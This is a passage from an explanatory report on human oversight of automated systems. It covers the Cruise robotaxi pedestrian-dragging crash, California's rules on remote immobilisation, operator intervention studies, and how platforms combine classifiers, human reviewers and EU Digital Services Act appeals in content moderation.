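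The car was stationary for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise later explained that the software had misread the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move over. A side camera captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries.

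The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had almost no chance to prevent the dragging. If they connected five seconds after the impact, they had less than a second before the car began slowing on its own. Had they then reacted as quickly as the average driver in takeover experiments, they would have stopped it only about a second sooner, and their video was slightly delayed. The car needed to stay still until someone had looked at the scene, rather than depend on faster staff.

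Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff is justified after any collision, even under pressure to keep traffic moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suspects that Cruise's engineers were under pressure to clear the road quickly after months of criticism over cars that blocked traffic. Whether or not he is right, a ten-second wait for an answer blocks traffic for only ten seconds, whereas moving with someone under the car can be fatal. Some situations justify moving at once, such as being stopped in the path of a train, but a minor collision on a 25 mph street does not.

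He also thinks Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early. A person in the car would very probably have noticed running someone over, and Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. His claim that a safety driver might have prevented the first impact is less certain. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, and an alert driver might well have countered this. But the Uber crash in Tempe showed that safety drivers are not always alert.

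Supervision after the crash was also poor. A bystander called the emergency services, and the reports don't indicate that Cruise or its contractors did. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the impact and used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. The staff had seen and heard the impact, but Cruise at first classed the crash as minor. Its crisis team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged someone until 3:45 the next morning.

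More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators later that day. Cruise played or tried to play a full video at those meetings but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company never got them back.

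Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles that November. The regulator's letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation after the company had shut down its service. The remedy changed the software's default action and did not depend on a person stepping in.

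### California's rules for stopping and moving cars

California DMV rules adopted on 28 April 2026 give remote staff more direct power over a vehicle. Every remote driver and remote assistant must be able to immobilise it, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there without further action by the automated system. These requirements apply to both test vehicles and commercial services.

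The rules therefore let staff order a car to stop in a live lane, which companies otherwise try to avoid. That is right when someone may be under the car or the road ahead is on fire, but an assistant who misjudges the scene could leave the car in the way of traffic.

Companies have also had to be reachable in an emergency since 1 July 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They must run a dedicated phone line whenever a vehicle is on a public road, and someone who understands that vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Emergency workers beside the car must be able to reach such a person just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must then be able to immobilise the car, let the emergency worker move it, or make it move as the worker directs.

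These powers would have helped the rescuers in the Cruise crash, who needed assurance that the car would not move again. They would have done little during the seven seconds when the car was dragging the pedestrian. California also requires companies to describe how they decide how many assistants to have available, but the provision sets no minimum.

Emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area. The California DMV announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that cars already in the area must leave. The regulation is a little weaker. It gives the company two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. The announcement also mentions access to manual override systems, but under the regulation emergency workers can use one only if the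 car has it.

Companies must now report immobilisations too, including how long each lasted and whether the car stood on rail tracks or blocked an emergency vehicle. But an immobilisation counts only if the car stopped in an active lane and a person had to retrieve or drive it. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then continues on remote advice apparently does not count, so many of the stops in the San Francisco blackout would probably have gone unreported.

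### When people step in needlessly

People who can stop or take over a machine sometimes do so when it would have managed on its own. Bogg and Birrell studied this at Coventry University in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026). Their 24 participants watched videos from simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine driverless cars, and had to spot any car that was stuck and assign it to another operator. The screen showed each car's forward view, a short message about why it had stopped, and a timer.

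Normally the border around a car's video turned amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds. Participants had learned that amber meant the car was probably only waiting, for instance at traffic lights. Near the end of each session, the researchers withheld the amber border from one car during a long stop. People intervened more often without the amber border, both when the car needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help.

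The alert therefore reduced both needless and useful interventions. In signal detection terms, it seems to have raised people's threshold for acting more than it helped them tell when action was needed. This may do more harm than good, because a missed intervention could leave a car across a tram line, whereas a needless one only wastes an operator's time.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured people that the car was aware of its situation, which countered their urge to intervene. People were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (correlation 0.83). Stops to let passengers in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all needless interventions. Participants could not see the passengers' progress, and one began to suspect a malfunction as time passed. Several asked for updates or a camera inside the car, which might remove much of the doubt without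 discouraging useful interventions.

Another possible explanation for the result is that participants were used to seeing amber, so its absence looked like a fault. People who had never had the alert might have behaved differently. The trial measured needless interventions but not the harm they can do, because it involved no real traffic and intervening only meant passing the car to someone else. The crashes involving Tesla's remote drivers are better evidence that an intervention can do harm.

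The car's messages had the strongest influence. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car requested it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car confirm when it is working as expected and send nothing when it is unsure. But if the software is confidently wrong, as Cruise's was when it misread the collision and pulled over, a supervisor could see a reassuring message when stopping the car matters most.

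## What do human reviewers do when software moderates content?

Social media platforms handle too many moderation cases for people to look closely at each one, so software decides many of them and selects which others a person will see. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, a platform must file a public record when it removes or restricts a post. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million of these records from eight large platforms for the second half of 2025.

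### From upload to decision

Suppose someone uploads a photograph with a threatening caption. The platform first compares the picture with a database of material it already banned. An exact comparison would miss a cropped or brightened copy, so the software reduces each picture to a short code that changes little when the picture is slightly altered. PDQ, a method Facebook released in 2019, shrinks the picture, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 256 ones and zeros. Two pictures usually count as a match if at most 31 of those digits differ.

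Matching is fast, but it repeats any mistake in the database. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews some decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, described how Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to such a database. The software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the database until the case reached the Board.

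If nothing matches, the classifier's score determines whether the software removes the post, leaves it up or queues it for human review. Facebook said in 2020 that it would rank its queue by how severe the harm could be, how likely the post was to break a rule and how fast it was spreading. A post that scores 0.65 and will probably reach 40,000 people accounts for 26,000 expected views of harmful material, while one that scores 0.90 and will reach 50 people accounts for 45. A reviewer may therefore see the first post within minutes but never get to the second.

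The reviewer compares the post with the written policy and chooses an action, such as removing it, hiding it from minors, leaving it up or passing it to a specialist. The platform may then add a picture from the post to its matching database or use the decision to train the next classifier, so one reviewer's mistake can affect posts that no person reviews.

### Moving the thresholds

In the earlier example of a classifier for threats of violence, the platform might receive a million posts a day, of which 7,200 break the rule. Its reviewers might be able to check 3,000 a day.

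| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 920 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Below 0.60 | 993,000 | 1,420 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that reviewers start with the highest scores and never make mistakes, and that violations are spread evenly within each band.

| Software removes from | Reviewers' queue starts at | Posts queued | Posts wrongly removed | Harmful posts left up |
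|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 | 7,000 | 0 | 4,320 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 5,000 | 40 | 2,720 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 3,000 | 40 | 2,720 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 4,000 | 120 | 2,070 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 2,000 | 520 | 1,420 |

Without automatic removal, reviewers spend the whole day on posts the software has already scored as almost certainly harmful, and most of the harmful posts stay up. Raising the review threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 shortens the queue but changes nothing else, because reviewers only have time for posts with higher scores.

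Lowering the removal threshold changes what people see. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 removes another 650 harmful posts but adds 80 wrongful removals, or about eight harmful posts for each mistake. Lowering it further to 0.70 removes 650 more but adds 400 wrongful removals, or fewer than two harmful posts for each mistake. A platform might accept that rate for child abuse but not for insults. The 1,420 harmful posts that score below 0.60 stay up at every threshold in the table unless users report them.

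With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.60, 84% of the posts that reviewers open break the rule. Because agreeing with the software is usually right, reviewers can easily develop automation bias.

If half the reviewers left, the platform could keep the number of missed posts at 2,720 only by letting the software remove 1,500 more posts on its own. Wrongful removals would then rise from 40 to about 220.

### YouTube in 2020

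In March 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers out of the office, YouTube announced that it would rely more on software to remove videos without human review. It later explained that it had deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety to catch more violating videos. Removals in those areas more than tripled.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
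|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The restored videos made up 0.7% of removals in the first period and 1.4% in the second. The true share of wrongful removals was probably higher in both periods, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal.

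This is an imperfect natural experiment. People were also posting different things during the pandemic, and the first period already included two weeks with fewer reviewers. YouTube lost reviewers and tightened its settings at the same time, so its figures can't be used to separate the two effects. But it tightened the settings because it had fewer reviewers, and the figures changed in the direction expected from the arithmetic. The figures don't show how much harmful material the stricter software kept off the site, so they can't be used to judge whether the choice was wrong. By September 2020 YouTube was bringing more human reviewers back.

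### What platforms report in Europe

The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the region, compared with 6,354 in October 2024. If they made all of the other removals, each moderator removed only about 13 uploads per working day, so they must spend most of their time on other work, such as reviewing posts they decide to leave up.

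Social Media Today reported that, according to TikTok, 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". Even if that rate continued into 2026, the software would have wrongly removed more than two million uploads in six months. The rate would also be much stronger evidence of accuracy if people rechecked a random sample of decisions than if TikTok counted every removal without a successful appeal as correct.

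Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' own figures for late 2025. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, recall is the share of rule-breaking posts the software flagged, and accuracy is the share of all posts it classified correctly.

| Platform | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 100% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 100% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 99% |
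| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 86.4% | 0.15% | 98.9% |

Accuracy is the least informative of these figures because nearly every post is harmless, so software can miss most harmful posts and still be right almost every time. In the worked example, software that removes posts scoring 0.95 or more has an accuracy of 99.5% and a precision of 98%, but a recall of only 27%.

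The platforms also seem to have tested very different sets of posts. Facebook can combine a recall of 52% with an accuracy that rounds to 100% only if no more than about one in 100 of the posts it tested broke a rule. TikTok's three figures are consistent only if nearly all the posts it tested broke a rule. Snapchat's accuracy is too low to come from the same posts as its precision and recall, so at least one of the three figures must have been averaged differently. Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its software catches fewer than two in every 1,000 rule-breaking posts, although YouTube reports near-perfect recall for adverts. The low figure seems more likely to reflect an unusual definition than such poor performance.

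Platforms also disagree about what counts as automated. In the public database, TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, even though it dated practically all its decisions to the day the post appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible for purely manual work. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no individual decision as fully automated. The reports and the database also conflict on totals. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative against users' posts, but filed database records for only 170,000 of them.

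Since July 2025 all platforms have had to use the same report template, which made it possible to find these conflicts but did not remove them. The Commission met platforms on 2 December 2026 to discuss inconsistencies and data quality, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation*.

Staff numbers are also easy to misread. A moderator who speaks three languages may appear three times in a platform's count by language. Meta lists every EU moderator as proficient in English and also uses some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers to review posts from outside the EU. YouTube lists 6,024 moderators with no particular language.

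Platforms have worryingly few moderators for small languages, however they count them. Euronews (2024) reported that in 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight who covered both Croatian and Serbian, and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. If eight people each work 40 hours a week, with shifts spread evenly around the clock, fewer than two are on duty at a time on average, even without holidays or illness.

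### Time, targets and distress

Transparency reports give little idea of how reviewers work. Lawsuits and journalism offer more detail, though often from people with a grievance.

Candie Frazier, who reviewed TikTok videos for a contractor, sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, in California in December 2021. The complaint alleged 12-hour shifts, a limit of 25 seconds per video and three to ten videos on screen at once. If the allegations were accurate, a reviewer would have had time to recognise a weapon but little time to look up a slang word or work out whether a speaker was making a threat or quoting one.

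Extra time does not help reviewers who can't see the context they need. "I'm going to kill you" can be a threat or a joke between friends playing a game, and the earlier messages would usually show which. A reviewer who sees only that comment, perhaps in a language they learned at school, has to guess.

Accuracy targets can make guessing more attractive. In 2019 Casey Newton of The Verge described a Facebook contractor's site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the target was 95%. Auditors checked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions each moderator made in a week. With a sample of 50, a moderator who is right 95% of the time would miss the target in 46% of weeks by chance. The score also measures agreement with the auditor, so a moderator who expects the auditor to misread a joke has a reason to make the same decision.

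Some of the material is extremely disturbing. Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator, sued the company in 2018 over post-traumatic stress disorder. The case covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators in four American states. In 2020 Facebook agreed to settle it for $52 million and to provide tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. In 2024, lawyers in a case against Meta and its contractor in Kenya filed medical reports on 144 moderators. The doctor who examined them found that 81% had severe post-traumatic stress. These moderators were suing and had volunteered to be examined, so the figure cannot be applied to moderators in general, but it leaves little doubt that the work can do serious harm.

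Distress probably also affects reviewers' decisions, because a reviewer who dreads the next video has a reason to look away early. The tools that Facebook promised may help a little. In 2019 two Google researchers, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, found that showing images in grey reduced their emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

### Labels, explanations and rules

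A classifier's output could help reviewers use their few seconds better. Agostina Calabrese and colleagues tested this with professional moderators in 2024. General explanations of why a post might be hateful did not change the moderators' speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Explanations that picked out the parts of the post relevant to the policy cut decision times by 7.4%, a modest gain that does not necessarily mean better decisions.

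In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people choose in advance where the software could act, instead of checking its answers one by one. Participants searched for a keyword, read comments that contained it and judged whether the model handled them well. If it did, they added the keyword as a rule, which let the model flag toxic comments containing that word. The model took no action on comments that matched no rule.

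The 240 participants were online workers, most of whom knew little about moderation. Some saw only the model's label for each comment. Others also saw highlights on the words that led to the label, with or without a list of the words the model relied on most. A comparison group had no model and wrote rules that flagged every comment containing a keyword.

The participants' rules made the model more precise on Wikipedia comments like those in its training data, where it was also more precise than plain keyword rules. On Reddit comments, which differed from its training data, the participants' rules again made the model more precise, but still no more precise than plain keyword rules. Highlights and word lists did not make the rules more precise on either site, and on Reddit, participants who saw the word list chose a less precise set of rules than those who saw only labels.

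The experiment rewarded people for how many comments they flagged and how accurately, and did not count toxic comments that contained none of their keywords. Conditional delegation therefore looks better suited to limiting wrongful removals than to finding everything harmful. Moderators care about wrongful flags. When Lai and colleagues let an earlier version of the model flag comments in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because its flags were wrong too often.

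Large language models can read a policy and apply it to a post, and research on them mostly proposes a different division of work. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes models that decide easy cases and help people with hard ones, for example by highlighting the relevant clause of the policy. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a model to look for what an existing judgement may have missed. The model names a pattern in the text, such as promoting violence, and quotes a short excerpt, which a reviewer can check much more easily than a score alone.

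Sending hard cases to human reviewers works only if the software can identify them. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gave 1,854 American adults and six reasoning models pairs of posts and asked which post was more likely to break a policy resembling X's. People and models responded to difficulty in similar ways. A model's difficulty with a post could therefore be a signal to send it to a person, but that person is likely to find the post hard too. If a model confidently misreads a post, the software will treat it as easy and no reviewer will see it.

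### Replacing reviewers

Platforms have begun using language models to replace reviewers as well as to assist them. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) cites the Financial Times' sources as saying that by June 2026 language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. The sources expected this to save billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aimed to hand over more than 90% of the work for some formats by the end of the year, in a plan that covered adverts as well as posts. Meta reported about 7,700 moderation staff for the EU in March and about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today.

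TikTok cut trust and safety jobs for a second straight year, in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, 2026, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*). It also planned to close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, including those of moderators (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). In Dublin, it expected a net loss of about 300 staff after creating 320 new posts (The Irish Times, 2026, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*).

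Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that TikTok and Meta are cutting moderation jobs in Europe by automating some of the work and moving some of it elsewhere.

Workers have objected to the shift toward AI moderation over safety as well as jobs. TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over a plan to replace them with AI and contractors, and dismissed moderators were still fighting the company in November 2026 (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). That month, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were running moderation and that some teams had been cut by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed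 up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating content, and found 10% more violations. If reviewers got 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, the software would get about 87 wrong. Both Meta and the employees could be right, because an average across all posts is weak evidence of how well the software handles sarcasm in a language with few speakers, the kind of case the employees described. The comparison also depends on how much time and context the reviewers had, since software that outperforms someone with 25 seconds per video might not outperform the same person with two minutes.

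The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Two tired reviewers will often make different mistakes, but a model can misclassify every similar post in the same way until someone notices. A platform with fewer reviewers has fewer people who could notice such an error.

In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta also began publishing a global measure of "enforcement precision" to track its progress in making fewer mistakes. A platform can improve its precision simply by removing less. In the worked example, raising the threshold for automatic removal from 0.70 to 0.95 increases precision from 90% to 98% but leaves nearly twice as many harmful posts up. Precision is therefore informative only alongside an estimate of what the software missed.

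The best argument for replacing reviewers may be that the work can traumatise them. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's remark that people disapprove when human moderators suffer from the work, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when software takes it over. Using software for the most graphic and clear-cut material would spare reviewers the worst of it, and such cases need little judgement. That does not justify removing people from ambiguous cases, which are often less disturbing and depend most on reviewers' knowledge of a language or place. At Meta, people usually still handle appeals. As software makes more of the first decisions, a wrongly removed post is increasingly likely to reach a person only if its author appeals.

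## Do appeals correct wrongful moderation decisions?

An appeal overrides a moderation decision after the harm has occurred. A driver who brakes in time prevents a crash, but an author who wins an appeal gets back a post that nobody could see while it was down. The delay may hardly matter for a holiday photograph, but a notice about a demonstration is almost useless if it is restored after the event.

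### The route through the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a post in the EU to send the author a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of software, and explain how to challenge the outcome. Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can complain in the same way if the platform leaves it up.

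Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that there are nine such bodies. It was written by Eder, Russo and colleagues, who work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays little or nothing. A dispute should normally take no more than 90 days. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. Users can still go to court.

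### How often platforms reverse themselves

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversal rate varies widely between companies. The table uses monthly averages for the second half of 2025, which the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati compiled from the platforms' reports for *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026).

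| Platform | Complaints a month in the EU | Median time to decide | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 1.9 hours | 46% |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 12 minutes | 40% |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 1.1 hours | 30% |
| X | 105,156 | 104 hours | 6% |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 4 hours | 27% |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 7.3 hours | 28% |
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 7 hours | 69% |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 11 hours | 12% |

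X's reversal rate is low mainly because three-quarters of the complaints it received never reached a decision. It reversed about a quarter of those it decided, close to YouTube's rate.

Complaint totals based on YouTube's own figures differ widely. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 7 million YouTube complaints for the same half-year and a reversal rate of 9.6%, whereas the Danish figures imply about 400,000 complaints. Where a company gave no overall figure, Maynard added its separate totals for adverts and other content, which may explain the gap.

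People also complain about moderation decisions more often on some platforms than on others. Based on the Danish figures, TikTok made about 52 million moderation decisions a month on its own initiative and received one complaint for every 21, while Pinterest made about 30 million and received one for every 540.

### What does "not solely" automated mean?

Article 20, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints and bars the platform from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". If software recommends rejecting a complaint and a reviewer confirms this three seconds later, the decision is not literally "solely" automated, because a person took part. But if the reviewer would have confirmed any recommendation, the oversight was nominal and the decision was in effect fully automated.

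A stricter reading would require that the reviewer could have reached a different answer. The reviewer would need authority to reverse the decision, time to look at the post in context, and access to the author's side of the story. European regulators already interpret a similar phrase in data protection law in roughly this way, so token human involvement does not count.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission's concern was that users could not properly explain their disagreement or supply supporting evidence. Meta denies any breach and says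 it has changed its appeals tools since the Digital Services Act came into force. If the Commission is right, the second reviewer sees little beyond what the first decision already took into account.

The platforms' reports do not show whether people or software handle the complaints. Meta's staff numbers would allow human review, since the roughly 7,700 moderation staff it reported for the EU in March 2026 could spend about half an hour on each Facebook and Instagram complaint if they did nothing else. But the speed of the decisions suggests that people do not review every complaint. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that people process every non-duplicate user notice of illegal content, and that the median notice took 9.2 hours in the first half of 2025. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours. Notices can raise legal questions that complaints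 do not, so the difference is only weak evidence. A regulator could learn more by submitting test complaints about posts that the platform had clearly removed by mistake, attaching a software recommendation to reject each complaint, and counting how many removals the reviewers reversed.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose that a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 20 of the wrongful removals, and the platform restores 15 of those posts. Users also appeal 30 correct removals, and the platform upholds them all. The platform has reversed 15 of the 50 decisions appealed, a reversal rate of 30%, although its error rate is 10%. After the appeals, 85 wrongly removed posts are still down, 80 because nobody appealed and five because the appeal failed.

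The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals:

| What changes | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Posts restored | Reversal rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30 | 15 | 30% | 85 |
| Appealing gets easier for everyone | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30% | 70 |
| Fewer people appeal without good reason | 20 | 5 | 15 | 60% | 85 |

The platform corrects twice as many mistakes in the second row, but its reversal rate stays the same. In the third row, the rate doubles without making anyone better off.

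The platform could estimate its error rate by having reviewers recheck a random 200 of the 1,000 removals without seeing the first decision. About 20 would be wrong, and the estimate would usually fall between 6% and 14%. The sample would include removals that were never appealed, perhaps because the users did not understand the notice or expected to lose. It would also show whether the errors fall mostly on one language or group. A second sample, of posts the platform had left up, would show what it had missed. The second reviewers would make some mistakes too, but those mistakes would not depend on who chose to appeal.

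Appeals can correct a wrongful removal only if someone complains. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid content in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about such removals, and restored 786,000 items, equal to 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of the removals. Complaints amounted to 23% of removals for bullying and harassment but less than 4% of removals for spam, so appeals are much less likely to reveal errors in spam removal.

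For each language, Meta also publishes the share of automated actions on Facebook posts that it later reversed. The share was 5.9% for Slovenian and 24.7% for Maltese. The software may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may be more likely to complain. Meta cautions that some restored posts were not errors and that some errors are never restored. It says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by software and reviewers. The audit results would be far more informative than the reversal share, which Meta gives as its indicator of accuracy.

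### Winning on the merits and winning by default

Very few disputes reach bodies outside the platforms. Maynard counts 14,989 submissions to these bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Of the 7,770 disputes the bodies decided, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may judge themselves too leniently. But platforms often lose because they do not send the disputed content, which probably explains much of the high rate.

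Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates decisions made after seeing the content from those made by default. The Centre is a dispute body in Dublin that started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to RTÉ. It asks the platform for the content and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. In the year to March 2026, it upheld 1,193 platform decisions, overturned 1,714 after seeing the content, and overturned 7,378 by default. Users therefore won 88% of all the Centre's decisions and 59% of those made after it saw the content.

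| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned on the merits | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Reported post left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

A default decision shows that the platform did not cooperate, not that it made a mistake. The Centre agreed with most of the suspensions it could examine on the merits, though platforms may have sent it an unrepresentative selection. Platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. User Rights has the same problem. It expected platforms to provide the post in disputes over restricted content, but it decided two-thirds of these disputes on the basis that information was missing, nearly always in the user's favour.

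Users who win an appeal do not necessarily get anything restored. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta. Some succeeded without a ruling, because User Rights first passes their explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision. Such reversals ended 36% of User Rights' completed cases, with rates ranging from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Having someone at the platform read the user's explanation may therefore help more than a formal decision two months later.

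### When a harmful post stays up

For people who report a post, the harm continues while they wait. Their appeals to the company also succeed less often than appeals from people whose posts were removed. In the first half of 2025, Facebook decided to remove ordinary content after about 10% of complaints from people whose reports it had rejected, while 35% of complaints about removed posts led to the post being restored. For adverts and other business content, 306,193 complaints about rejected reports led to 803 removals, or about one in 380.

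Many people report posts that they dislike but that break no rule, so a low rate alone is not evidence of neglect. The Appeals Centre's results make the low rate harder to dismiss. The Centre reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up a post reported for hate speech, and it disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. The share was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube. YouTube told the BBC that it enforces its hate speech policy rigorously, according to MyJoyOnline.

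These cases are not a random sample either. Three civil society organisations, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the posts the Centre reviewed. Those posts account for nearly half of its decisions on the merits about material left up. The organisations know the rules and presumably choose clear violations. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that the software had missed or that platforms had not assessed. This supports the concern about how few moderators cover small languages, though it does not show how common such posts are.

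The Centre knows of only a handful of these decisions that the platforms have carried out. In March 2026 another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse on Instagram around a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre overturned Meta's decisions in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments were still online.

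### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board to review a few of its hardest decisions, and pays for it through an independent trust. Users can apply to the Board after an appeal to Meta fails. In 2023 the Board received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions. It looks for cases that raise wider questions, so it cannot serve as an ordinary appeal court. Unlike the EU's certified bodies, the Board can make binding decisions on individual posts, which Meta must carry out unless doing so could break the law. The Board's wider recommendations are not binding, but Meta must answer them publicly.

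Some of those recommendations concern automated enforcement. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although the rules allowed nudity in such posts. Meta restored the post after the Board chose the case. The Board recommended better detection of text within images and continuous audits of a representative sample of automated removals. Meta improved the detection, which over 30 days in early 2023 helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. Meta's description of its random audits broadly matches the second recommendation.

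After software repeatedly removed a Colombian cartoon because of a mistaken database entry, the Oversight Board told Meta to recheck entries with many successful appeals. Meta now says it tracks how many people appeal each automated tool's actions and how often they win, and that it rechecks database entries with abnormal results. It does not report how many entries these checks have corrected.

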